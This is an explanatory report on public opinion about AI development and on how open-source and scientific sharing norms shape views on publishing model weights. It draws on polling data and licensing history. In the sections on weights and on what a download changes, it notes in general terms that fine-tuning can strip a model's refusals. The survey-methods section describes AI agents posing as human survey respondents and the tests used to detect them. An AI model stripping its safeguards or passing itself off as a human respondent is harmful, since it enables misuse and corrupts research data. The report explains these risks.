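# Public Opinion on AI Development and the Influence of Open-Source Values on Attitudes to Model Release

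## What does it mean to release an AI model, and whose opinions are known?

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) includes what people think about the pace of AI development, the companies that lead it and the rules that should bind them. It also includes views on whether a company that has trained a model should publish it for anyone to download, or keep it and sell access. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published models that developers around the world build on, while the newest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run only on computers that those firms or their cloud partners control. Many programmers and scientists favour publication, partly because they apply to AI the open-source belief that people should be free to use, study, change and share software. Others fear how strangers might use a powerful model that nobody can take back.

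### What weights are

Today's AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of small processing units. A weight is a number that records the strength of the link between two units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes on very large collections of text, images or sound. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) explains that developers usually first train a language model to predict words in general text, then train it on narrower tasks such as answering questions. The weights hold what the model has learned, while its designers set the rest in advance, mainly the rules for passing numbers from one layer to the next.

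The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware. A laptop or even a phone is enough for a small model, but the largest need expensive servers and people who know how to operate them. Users can give the model confidential records without sending them to another company, and researchers can examine the numbers inside the model as it runs, which a chat window does not allow. Users can also continue the training with new examples, which is called fine-tuning. It works equally well for a community that wants a model to handle its neglected language and for someone who wants a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

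### From a closed model to an open one

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open, and argues that developers choosing among them must weigh the concentration of power against the control of risk. At the closed end, outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. An app or website gives some access by letting people type requests and read answers. An application programming interface (API) gives more by letting a customer's own software send requests, so a firm can build a product on a model it never holds. OpenAI has also let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through an API. In all these cases the company keeps the weights, and such models are usually called closed.

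Developers can also move along the scale over time. In a staged release, they first publish smaller or weaker versions, or admit a few users, and watch for harm before going further. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a developer offering a model through an API, then publishing the weights later if it is confident that the risk is small. Some products stop at the restricted stage. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its general product, Claude Fable 5.2, but has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that pass a verification programme can buy access. The same roundup lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max as closed, although Alibaba is known for publishing models.

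An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer usually withholds the training data and much of the code, and the licence may restrict how people use the model, as Llama's does. Fewer developers publish the weights, data and code together. Strictly, an open-source model is one released with enough of these for others to study, change and share it freely, though programmers still dispute how much is enough. Few models called open source meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, although Mozilla campaigns for openness and had reason to find some that did. The report does cite a public consortium in Switzerland that released the weights, data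 and training code of a national model.

In everyday speech, "open source" covers both kinds, so some survey answers are hard to interpret. A respondent who approves of "open-source AI" may have in mind a fully documented scientific model or simply a free download.

### What a download changes

While a model stays on its maker's servers, the maker can enforce rules of use, watch for abuse and cut off offenders. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) discusses this arrangement as structured access. The maker can also fix a fault for every user at once.

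People who download a model can run, study and adapt it without an account or permission, even if the company that made it raises its prices or goes bankrupt. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe release as one-directional: a company can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse the release. The company also can't see what people do with their copies, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which will deter casual misuse, but anyone who has kept a copy can still share it.

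A model's safeguards can also weaken, because it learns to refuse harmful requests largely through training, and further training can undo this, sometimes by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data eroded the refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of a release as irreversible and able to cross borders. A company's decision to release a model can therefore have lasting effects on people in other countries.

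These points are not much disputed. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models, co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, which describes the benefits of openness at length as well as the fact that release cannot be undone. People disagree about how to value a property that lets a clinic keep patient records on its own premises and also lets a criminal work unobserved. Keeping a model closed does not guarantee control, because thieves could steal the weights, although there were no known confirmed cases as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The stakes also depend on how good the published models are. Mozilla, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, put the best of them about four months behind the best closed models in September 2026.

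### Whose opinions

The groups whose views appear in the evidence differ in what they know about model release and what they stand to gain from it. Members of the public mostly encounter AI through apps. AI researchers build and study models, and some need model weights for their own work. Software developers build other firms' models into products, and those firms cannot cut off their access to a model once it is published. Companies and campaign groups defend their interests in policy papers, responses to governments and polls they pay for.

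Combining the opinions of the public and AI experts gives misleading results. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed them separately, including 5,410 US adults in August 2024. A news summary, *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. It also reports that 51% of the public were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts. Pooling the two groups in equal numbers would put the optimistic share at about 37%, which represents neither group's views.

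Pollsters define "the public" differently. Some sample from all adults, Fox News drew registered voters from a national voter file, and others count only people likely to vote.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The most careful surveys pick people at random. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, draws US households by lot, invites them to join a standing panel by mail, telephone and visits, and samples that panel for each poll. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports a poll of 1,165 people with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,165), or 2.9 points, but the poll's sample design and weighting increased it. The margin for political independents alone was 8.2 points, so small differences between parties could be due to chance.

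The margin of error covers only chance differences in who was sampled. About 24.9% of the households NORC approached joined the panel and 29.7% of the members it invited finished the survey, for an overall response rate of 7.4%. If the other 92.6% think differently about AI in ways that weighting by age or education doesn't correct, no formula will reveal it. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue this point strongly in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*. They would also account for panel members who drop out when calculating response rates, and they put current rates for the most rigorous surveys at 1.6% to 3.4%. In one analysis they cite, all 81 of the 2020 pre-election polls with random samples overstated Joe Biden's share of the vote.

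Most AI polls use cheaper opt-in panels, made up of people who signed up to answer questions, often for rewards. The pollster then weights their answers to resemble the population. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) tested three opt-in samples and three random panels on 28 measures with known values, such as smoking and the receipt of benefits. The random panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points. Enns and Marshall of Verasight, which sells both kinds of sample, object that the three opt-in samples used crude quotas and that better opt-in methods exist. Bilgen and Dutwin of NORC, which sells a random panel, describe opt-in sampling as a gamble with unknown odds in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*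 (2026).

Neither side can settle the matter for AI, because there is no official record of what people think about publishing model weights against which to check a poll. It is sensible to trust large majorities in either kind of sample and to disregard a five-point difference between two opt-in polls. The published margins of error do not help much. A May poll by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, which recruits volunteers, had a margin of 2.7 points. The American Association for Public Opinion Research considers such a figure misleading for an opt-in sample, according to guidance that Langer (2026) quoted at its conference that same week.

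Another problem with opt-in surveys is that some respondents may be AI programs. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried twelve detection tests on 211 people in person and on a range of AI agents, then applied the five that worked to seven survey platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one test varied widely by platform, from 6% to 41%, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Those who failed skewed the results, because they rated using AI to fill in surveys as much more ethical than other respondents did. Verasight's panel had one of the lower failure rates, at 8.6%, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk had the highest. Mechanical Turk was also the exception in a study reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), which found probable chatbot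 answers in fewer than 1% of responses from twelve other providers. The survey firm Prolific paid for that study and has not opened its detection tool to outside researchers. The higher figures from Zhang and colleagues probably include some humans who pasted or looked up their answers.

Campaign groups also commission polls. Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) asked 1,800 registered voters whether they agreed that AI will, among other things, eliminate or reduce job opportunities, and 69% did. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) and Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) come from groups that also want changes in AI policy. The fieldwork can be sound, but the client usually chooses the topics and often the wording, which can change answers considerably, and it can choose not to publish an unwelcome result. Such a poll is most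 useful when the group publishes the full questions.

Surveys of researchers have a different weakness, since the population is small and busy. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) gathered 2,385 respondents, mostly through one large machine-learning conference, but by its own estimate reached only about 6% of authors and 11.2% of reviewers. It warns that people with the strongest views were the most likely to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large the effect of self-selection might be. Before the event, at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster was around 50%, while a 2023 survey of AI researchers had found a median of 5%. Slightly different wording and two years of AI progress account for some of the gap, but people who attend a talk on AI catastrophe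 are not a random sample.

A public consultation, in which a government agency invites written comments, does not survey a sample of the public. Companies, trade associations and campaigners have staff to write replies, and a campaign can give its supporters a ready-made text. Officials read consultations for arguments and facts, and a count of the replies for and against is weak evidence of what the country thinks. Open letters don't sample opinion either. A thousand signatures show that a thousand people endorse a text, but not how many of their colleagues read it and declined to sign.

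Studying people's behaviour avoids the difficulties of asking for their opinions, but it requires guessing at their motives. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, where a download is any request to the server for a model file. Automated software tests and bots therefore inflate the count, while a firm that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reduces part of this noise by using internal Hugging Face records with duplicates removed. Even a perfect count would measure use rather than opinion, since a developer may pick a model because it is free and fits on one graphics card, with no view on whether its maker should have released it.

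Estimates of which models people use also depend on where use is measured. Chinese laboratories' models accounted for about 75% of the text processed over two weeks in late 2026 on OpenRouter, a service used mainly by developers to reach many models, while American models had 81% of the market for app downloads in the third quarter, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Most people who download an app are not developers.

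## Why do many programmers and scientists expect models to be shared?

Many people who now build with AI learned their trade in academic research, programming or both, and they apply those fields' older expectations about sharing to model weights. Academic researchers had a norm of publishing what they found. Programmers had a custom of passing code around so that others could improve it. The custom began in university computer rooms around 1960, and by the late 1990s programmers had written licences and definitions to protect it.

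### Scientific findings as common property

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists feel bound to follow. One was "communism", by which he meant the common ownership of knowledge. Findings, he wrote, are "a product of social collaboration and are assigned to the community". The discoverer keeps only the credit, so Boyle's law carries Boyle's name, but his heirs never had a say in who could use it.

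Merton also explained why ambitious scientists follow the norm. If credit is all a scientist can own, and it comes only with publication, then anyone who wants a reputation has to publish, preferably before a rival does. To Merton, secrecy breaks the norm even when nobody profits from it, as when the eighteenth-century English scientist Henry Cavendish kept important discoveries to himself. Merton thought people admired Cavendish's talent but disapproved of his secrecy.

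Merton inferred the norms from scientists' habits, their writings and their indignation at offenders. He ran no survey, and scientists who resent a rival's secrecy may still keep secrets themselves. Later critics proposed counter-norms. Merton himself saw that the ideal of sharing clashed with business. A US court had held in 1897 that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public, and some scientists responded by patenting their own work so that the public could use it.

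Merton's norm of sharing does not clearly apply to model weights. He wrote about findings, and an astronomer who publishes observations does not have to give away the telescope. A trained model is like a finding because it condenses what a training run extracted from text that millions of people wrote. It is also like the telescope because it is expensive and its owner can rent it out. Unlike the telescope's owner, though, a company can give others a copy of its model and keep using it.

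### Hackers, free software and open source

Levy (1984), in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution*, traced programmers' tradition of sharing to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who worked at night on a computer called the TX-0. They called themselves hackers, which then meant devoted hobbyists. The machine came with almost no software, so they wrote their own tools and left them in a drawer by the console for anyone to use and improve. Levy summarized this practice as "All information should be free". He reasoned that sharing saved people from rewriting programs that already existed and let everyone build on the best version. No one at MIT had written this rule down. Levy was describing what he thought the hackers silently agreed on, and many later programmers learned the ethic from his list of their principles. The book drew more than 130 new citations in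 2020 alone, according to Communications of the ACM.

Some hackers rejected the summary. In November 1984 Levy led a discussion at a conference of programmers, and Brand (1985) published the transcript. Mark Miller, a programmer, resented the suggestion that hackers as a group opposed intellectual property. Robert Woodhead, who co-wrote the game *Wizardry*, gave away the tools he had written but did not want anyone altering the game. Stewart Brand's remark that "information wants to be free" later became a slogan, but in the same comment he said that information also wants to be expensive, because the right information can change a person's life, and that the two pressures conflict.

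Levy pointed out at the same meeting that the early MIT hackers had little temptation to sell their software. Only about fifty computers could run Steve Russell's game *Spacewar*, so Russell could not have made money by selling it. Companies can sell a competitive AI model, so the hackers' example is weak evidence of how many would give one away.

Richard Stallman, an MIT programmer, turned the custom of sharing software into a set of rights. He had launched the GNU Project to write an operating system that everyone could share. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms. Users may run a program "as you wish, for any purpose", study and change it, pass on copies, and pass on their modified versions. The argument is that if users cannot change a program, its developer controls what they do with their own computers. "Free" does not refer to price, and people may sell free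 software. Stallman used copyright law to protect these freedoms. Under a "copyleft" licence such as the GNU General Public License, people may modify and redistribute a program as long as they pass on the same freedoms.

In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Eric Raymond argued instead that openness makes better software. He had watched Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system, publish new versions in the early 1990s, sometimes more than one a day, and treat users as fellow developers. Raymond concluded that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". People who use a program in different ways find different faults. Since they have the code, one of them can track down a fault and another, who knows that part of the program, can repair it. Raymond's evidence was Linux, a single and unusually popular project, which ran for months or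 years without a crash. Even popular code can go unchecked. Programmers overlooked Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software, for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

In 1998 supporters of Raymond's view founded the Open Source Initiative, which certifies licences. It based its rules on guidelines written by Debian, a volunteer project that publishes a version of Linux. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists the initiative's ten conditions and gives reasons for them. Developers must supply source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", because nobody can improve a program without changing it. A licence may not exclude any person, group or field of work.

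Nearly all open-source programs also meet Stallman's test, as the GNU Project acknowledges. The free software and open-source movements differ over why openness matters, which affects how their followers judge AI. People who value openness because it produces better software could accept a closed model that works better than the open ones. The GNU Project considers all nonfree distribution unethical, so by its principles distributing a closed model wrongs its users, however well the model works.

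### How sharing became part of a professional identity

The anthropologist Kelty (2008) argues in *Two Bits* that most programmers who hold these convictions start by using and writing free software rather than from an ideology, and that their political ideas change as they take part. In the Institute of Network Cultures interview *On the Culture of Free Software*, he says people become "geeks" by taking up certain habits, learning shared histories and becoming committed to certain ideals.

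Kelty calls such a community a "recursive public", meaning a group that builds and maintains what allows it to exist as a group. Free-software developers rely on networks, programs and licences that people like them created in order to meet. If one of these becomes private property, they lose some control over how they meet. Programmers who think this way could easily regard a closed AI model as a similar threat, particularly if it writes much of their code.

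*Coding Freedom* (2012) draws on fieldwork that Gabriella Coleman began in 2000 among free-software hackers in San Francisco, attending their user groups and conferences and following their online channels. She uses the term "productive freedom" for the institutions, legal devices and moral codes that let hackers improve on one another's work independently. The Debian project taught these codes formally. *Social contracts and code contracts*, a mailing-list post, quotes an account of the project in which applicants found a sponsor, learned the project's policies, packaged a program to its technical standards and met at least one existing member in person. The law professor James Grimmelmann, who reviewed Coleman's book for the online journal Jotwell, compared the process to legal education because applicants studied licences, applied them to new cases and took a written examination. After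 that training, a programmer is likely to see a badly drafted licence as a breach of professional ethics.

The codes were open to change. Coleman, in *Three Ethical Moments in Debian*, describes crises in which members re-examined values they had already adopted.

Both anthropologists studied committed participants years before companies began publishing large language models, and Coleman's hackers were mostly men from North America and Europe. Their work explains how the conviction forms but not how many of today's developers share it. Many developers choose open models for more practical reasons, such as cost.

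### How machine learning inherited these habits

Machine-learning researchers write papers and software, and they adopted customs from both science and programming. They post papers online as preprints before peer review, often with a link to the code. They also compare their systems on public benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with an agreed scoring method.

According to Stoltz and colleagues, benchmark competitions began as a way to curb exaggeration. In 1969 John Pierce complained that people were using glamour and deceit to win money for speech-recognition research. Researchers in the field responded by competing formally on measured results. This required shared test data and rules, so researchers had to share to earn credit, much as Merton had described.

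Researchers still catch errors by repeating one another's tests. Stoltz and colleagues cite a team that re-examined seven papers that each reported that a training method called reinforcement learning had improved a model's reasoning. The team found no such improvements, because the papers had understated how well the models did before the training. Making that check requires the original model as well as the paper. Another team examined 76 papers that reported solving certain equations faster with machine learning than with older numerical methods and found that 60 had understated the older methods' performance.

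When models were small, readers could often retrain one from a paper and its code. Few can afford to do that with a large language model, so in practice they need the weights to check or extend someone's result. In 2018, Google published the code and weights of BERT, an influential language model. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small open models, so that others can rerun the same task. The hosting site Hugging Face now holds more than two million models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026).

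Scientists never agreed unanimously that software should be open. In the early 2000s the ISCB, a professional society for computational biologists, opposed requiring scientists to release all grant-funded software as open source. It didn't object to open source itself, but wanted researchers and their institutions to choose how to distribute their work.

### Are weights like source code?

Source code is text that a trained person can read, so a programmer who wonders why a program rejects a valid password can look for the line responsible and change it. A large model's weights are billions of numbers, and a developer usually can't point to the ones that make it get a date wrong. In that respect, weights resemble a compiled program, the machine-readable version that vendors sell, which the Open Source Definition does not accept as source code.

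The GNU Project instead defines source code as the form of a program that developers change when they work on it. AI developers often adapt a model by fine-tuning its weights, without going back to the original training data, but to build a model from scratch they work on the data and the training code. By this definition, weights count as source code for modest changes but not for fundamental ones, which is one reason well-informed people disagree about whether releasing only the weights is enough.

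Weights and source code are equally easy to copy. At the 1984 conference, Andrew Fluegelman, a software author, called it "a trivial matter to make a perfect copy" of a finished program and give it to anyone in the world. The GNU Project bases part of its philosophy on the fact that software is easy to copy and objects such as chairs and sandwiches are not. But models and software differ in the cost of making the original. Brian Harvey, a schoolteacher at the same conference, had written a version of the LOGO programming language for his pupils by improving someone else's program. Volunteers cannot afford to train a leading model that way. They depend on a company or a government to give them a finished model, which they can adapt, but they cannot produce its successor.

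Companies that pay to train open models earn little from them relative to how much the models are used. Mozilla estimates that open models account for only 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative, citing Mozilla's report, puts their share of usage at 20%, while Mozilla put it at roughly a third when it launched the report. Maintainers of free software have the same problem, but their costs are much smaller.

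Raymond's argument about bugs applies only partly to AI models. Users of an open-weight model can find faults and look inside it for the causes, but repair is harder because fine-tuning a model to correct one error can change its behaviour elsewhere. A software maintainer can accept fifty corrections to fifty different files, but combining fifty separately retrained copies of a model is much less reliable, although researchers have had some success averaging the weights of related models. The Open Source Initiative adds that users who lack the data and the code may be unable to fully audit, improve or secure a model.

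The analogy between free software and AI models is weakest on harm. Free-software authors traditionally disclaim responsibility for what happens after release, and distribute their programs "WITHOUT ANY WARRANTY", in the words of a notice Coleman quotes. Criminals use free operating systems and encryption just as everyone else does. With ordinary software, openness at least helps defenders, because users can install a fix once someone reports a flaw. But when the danger is what a model can do for a malicious user, that user has no reason to install a fix.

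The GNU Project wrote its rules for free software with ordinary programs in mind. Under those rules, a program can reject certain inputs and still count as free, because users may remove the code that rejects them. By the same reasoning, a developer can train a free model to refuse dangerous requests, provided that users may train the refusal away. For someone worried about misuse, that permission is the main reason not to release the weights at all.

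### The Open Source AI Definition and the dispute over data

The Open Source Initiative responded to these difficulties in October 2024 with the Open Source AI Definition. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system, four freedoms taken from Stallman's. To make these freedoms usable, developers must provide the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

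Developers have to describe all the training data, including any that they cannot share, and explain where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list any data that is public or available from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it. But they don't have to publish the data itself (BigDATAwire, 2024).

The main reason for not requiring developers to publish all their training data is legal. An article on All Things Open argues that European Union law lets developers train on copyrighted text under certain exceptions but does not let them redistribute it. Requiring them to publish everything could force them to break the law or use smaller datasets, and it would rule out open-source AI built on medical records. The *OSAID FAQ* adds that material in the public domain in one country may not be in another. An earlier draft of the Open Source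 AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative discusses in *Explaining the concept of Data information*, expected a skilled person to build an equivalent system using "the same or similar data", but the final text dropped those words.

Critics from the free-software side think the definition is too lenient. The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, said in October 2024 that a machine-learning application is not free unless its training data also respects users' freedoms. It accepted that developers can have good moral reasons to withhold medical data, but would still call the result nonfree. There is also a practical case for requiring the data. Researchers who suspect that a model scored well because it saw the test questions in training need to search the training text, and a description of it isn't enough. A skilled person would also need a great deal of money to build an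 equivalent of a leading model.

Other people expected companies to find the definition too strict. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* predicted that Meta would be among those unhappy with it, because it published models without disclosing their training data. Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that trains open models, supported the definition and said it served independent researchers.

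The Open Source Initiative and its free-software critics disagree about what a definition is for. The Initiative wanted a standard that a developer could lawfully meet with a large modern model, while the critics wanted the word "free" to keep its full meaning, even if hardly any large model qualified.

### Releases that companies call "open"

Most well-known releases fall short even of the weaker standard. The Decoder reported that many current models, including Meta's Llama, did not meet the definition. All sixteen models that Mozilla checked lacked the data information. Mozilla printed the ten conditions of the older software definition next to that result, and those conditions do not mention training data. The two standards are easy to confuse, and a model can satisfy the older one, which concerns the licence, even if its maker discloses almost nothing about how it was made.

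Mozilla tells readers that it uses "open" to mean that people can download a model's weights. Others use the word less carefully. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* summarises a talk in which Gabriel Toscano of Duke University described a flood of models "claiming to be 'open'" and said that people understand the concept inconsistently. A company's name does not show whether a model is open either, since Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not those of Gemini.

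The loose use of "open source" matters because developers build many products on a few models. According to the Open Source Initiative, about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads there. If the makers of these models don't disclose what they filtered out of the training data, or why, their choices carry over unexamined into thousands of other products. People who assume "open source" means that someone outside the company could have checked those choices are usually mistaken.

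### Licences that forbid certain uses

Some developers publish weights but set conditions on their use. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and bans certain harmful uses. BLOOM, a multilingual model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, came with a "responsible AI" licence that prohibits uses such as giving medical advice. Such licences appeal to researchers who want to share their work without endorsing every use of it.

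Open-source purists reject, on principle, licences that restrict how software is used. Under the Open Source Definition, a licence "must not restrict anyone from making use of the program in a specific field". The Open Source Initiative gives business and genetic research as examples, and it added the rule mainly to stop licensors from excluding commercial users. *The Open Source Definition*, a chapter in an O'Reilly guide to software licensing, calls moral restrictions "antithetical to the notion of open source", however good the intentions. For example, abortion-rights activists might want to keep their code from opponents of abortion, and oil companies might want to keep theirs from environmental activists.

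The GNU Project goes further and holds that only the user's purpose counts, not the developer's. It rejects licences that make compliance with export controls a condition of use, unless the rule is trivial, though it recognises that developers cannot override the law. It also rejects licences that developers can revoke from users who have done nothing wrong. In his review, Grimmelmann writes of this neutrality, "Feeding the homeless is fine; so is building doomsday devices."

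Use restrictions also raise practical objections. Large programs combine hundreds of components, and if every author banned certain uses, nobody could be sure which uses remained. Criminals will ignore the bans, while a hospital's lawyer may turn down a model with a clause like BLOOM's for a project that the model's authors would have welcomed. Restrictions are more useful against an identifiable company, which the developer can sue. They give the developer some power over firms that would otherwise build surveillance products on its model, and purists deliberately give up that power.

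The 2024 AI definition keeps the old rule that people may use the system for any purpose. The only condition it expressly allows is copyleft, which requires people to release modified versions on the same terms. A system would fail the definition if its developer published the weights, the code and every training document but banned weapons research. Companies seem to find this rule easier to accept than the one about data. By the Open Source Initiative's count, half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have licences the Initiative has approved, so their makers don't limit what people may use them for.

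## What does the public think of AI development and the companies behind it?

Pollsters ask the public whether AI is moving too fast, whether it will do more harm than good, and whether they trust companies and governments to handle it. They seldom ask about the open-source licences and definitions that programmers have argued over for decades. Most of the detailed polling comes from the United States.

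### The pace of development

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In an AP-NORC Center (2026) poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% called AI's development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). Pew had asked 5,119 adults a similar question in February. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly.

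Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so nearly everyone chose one. If that difference explains the gap between the polls, people who would have said "not sure" mostly chose "about right" or "too slow" in the AP-NORC poll, and the majority who say "too fast" stayed the same size.

Other pollsters got similar results. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, about six in ten registered voters said in early 2026 that the use of AI was moving too quickly. In a YouGov (2026) poll on 9–11 May, 71% said AI was advancing too quickly. Majorities hold this view in both opt-in polls and random samples, so the result does not depend on how pollsters recruit respondents.

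In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% already wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

Few people seem to want a halt, though. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports as its main finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were also optimistic about scientific advances.

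Polls disagree about which groups think AI is advancing too quickly. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said it was. In AP-NORC's late September poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about half of Republicans did. The parties may have moved apart over the summer, as President Donald Trump resisted a slowdown out of fear of China, but the two polls used different methods, so they can't establish that. AP-NORC also found more concern about speed among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older, while Fox News found the reverse.

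### Fears and hopes

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a random panel twice in 2026, with 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. In the summer wave, 39% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years and 18% expected a positive one, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Across the two waves, the center asked about thirteen areas of life, and medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to help (57%) than to harm (16%). On personal privacy and data security, 69% expected harm and 6% expected benefit.

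Americans also tend to respond negatively when asked about AI's risks and benefits. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March, and 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits, while 34% thought the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026). Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 57% of 5,023 adults rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25% rated its benefits as high. Asked to explain in their own words, those who rated the risks as high most often mentioned the weakening of human skills and connections.

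Jobs are a more common worry in other polls. In a May 2026 CBS News poll, 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country and 18% expected it to increase them. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults, 71% feared that AI would put large numbers of people permanently out of work. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports that 67% of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll expected AI to have consequences beyond our control and 47% called it bad for humanity.

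People are less anxious about AI's effect on their own lives than on society. In Annenberg's spring wave, 29% worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, and 41% did not. Almost all the rest were out of the workforce. Pew found a similar gap in February, when 40% expected AI to affect society negatively and 31% expected it to affect them negatively.

Many Americans also think AI could be catastrophic. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In the 2023 poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, three in four voters thought it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Neither figure shows how likely respondents think these outcomes are. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very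 important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

These opinions have not kept people from using AI. Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though it worded the 2024 question slightly differently. Among all adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that use rose as views became more negative.

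Heavy users of AI are less pessimistic about its overall impact than people who do not use it. In Annenberg's summer wave, 29% of people who used AI many times a month or almost daily expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of those who had not used it in the past month. This gap does not prove that using AI changes minds, because people who dislike AI may avoid it. The two groups had similar expectations about privacy, with 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expecting harm.

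### How opinion has moved since 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed American adults in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. They found 41% supported the development of AI and 22% opposed it, while 28% took neither side and 10% didn't know. Jones (2026) quotes these results in *Support for AI Development* as the starting point for his own tracking. The respondents had little direct experience of AI systems that could hold a conversation, so the results don't measure current opinion.

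Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, asked Americans every week from 2020 to 2022 whether they supported or opposed developing AI. Over 82 weeks, the average answer never fell below the midpoint between support and opposition. Since April 2024 he has used an automated system to survey eleven people a day through the survey firm Prolific. They rate their agreement with the sentence "I support further development of artificial intelligence", which he scores from −3 to +3. The average was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the 30 days ending 31 May 2026.

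When Jones fitted two straight lines to the daily averages of support over that period, the best place to join them was around April 2025. Support rose by about 0.41 points a year before then and fell by about 0.98 points a year afterwards. He calls the analysis speculative. His respondents take surveys for pay, and only about 5% of the 8,551 were 65 or older. The latest average is still on the side of support, which fits the CBS News finding that people would rather slow AI than stop it.

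The annual survey by Gallup (2026) and Bentley University similarly found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most sharply among young adults. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten US adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share is nearly half.

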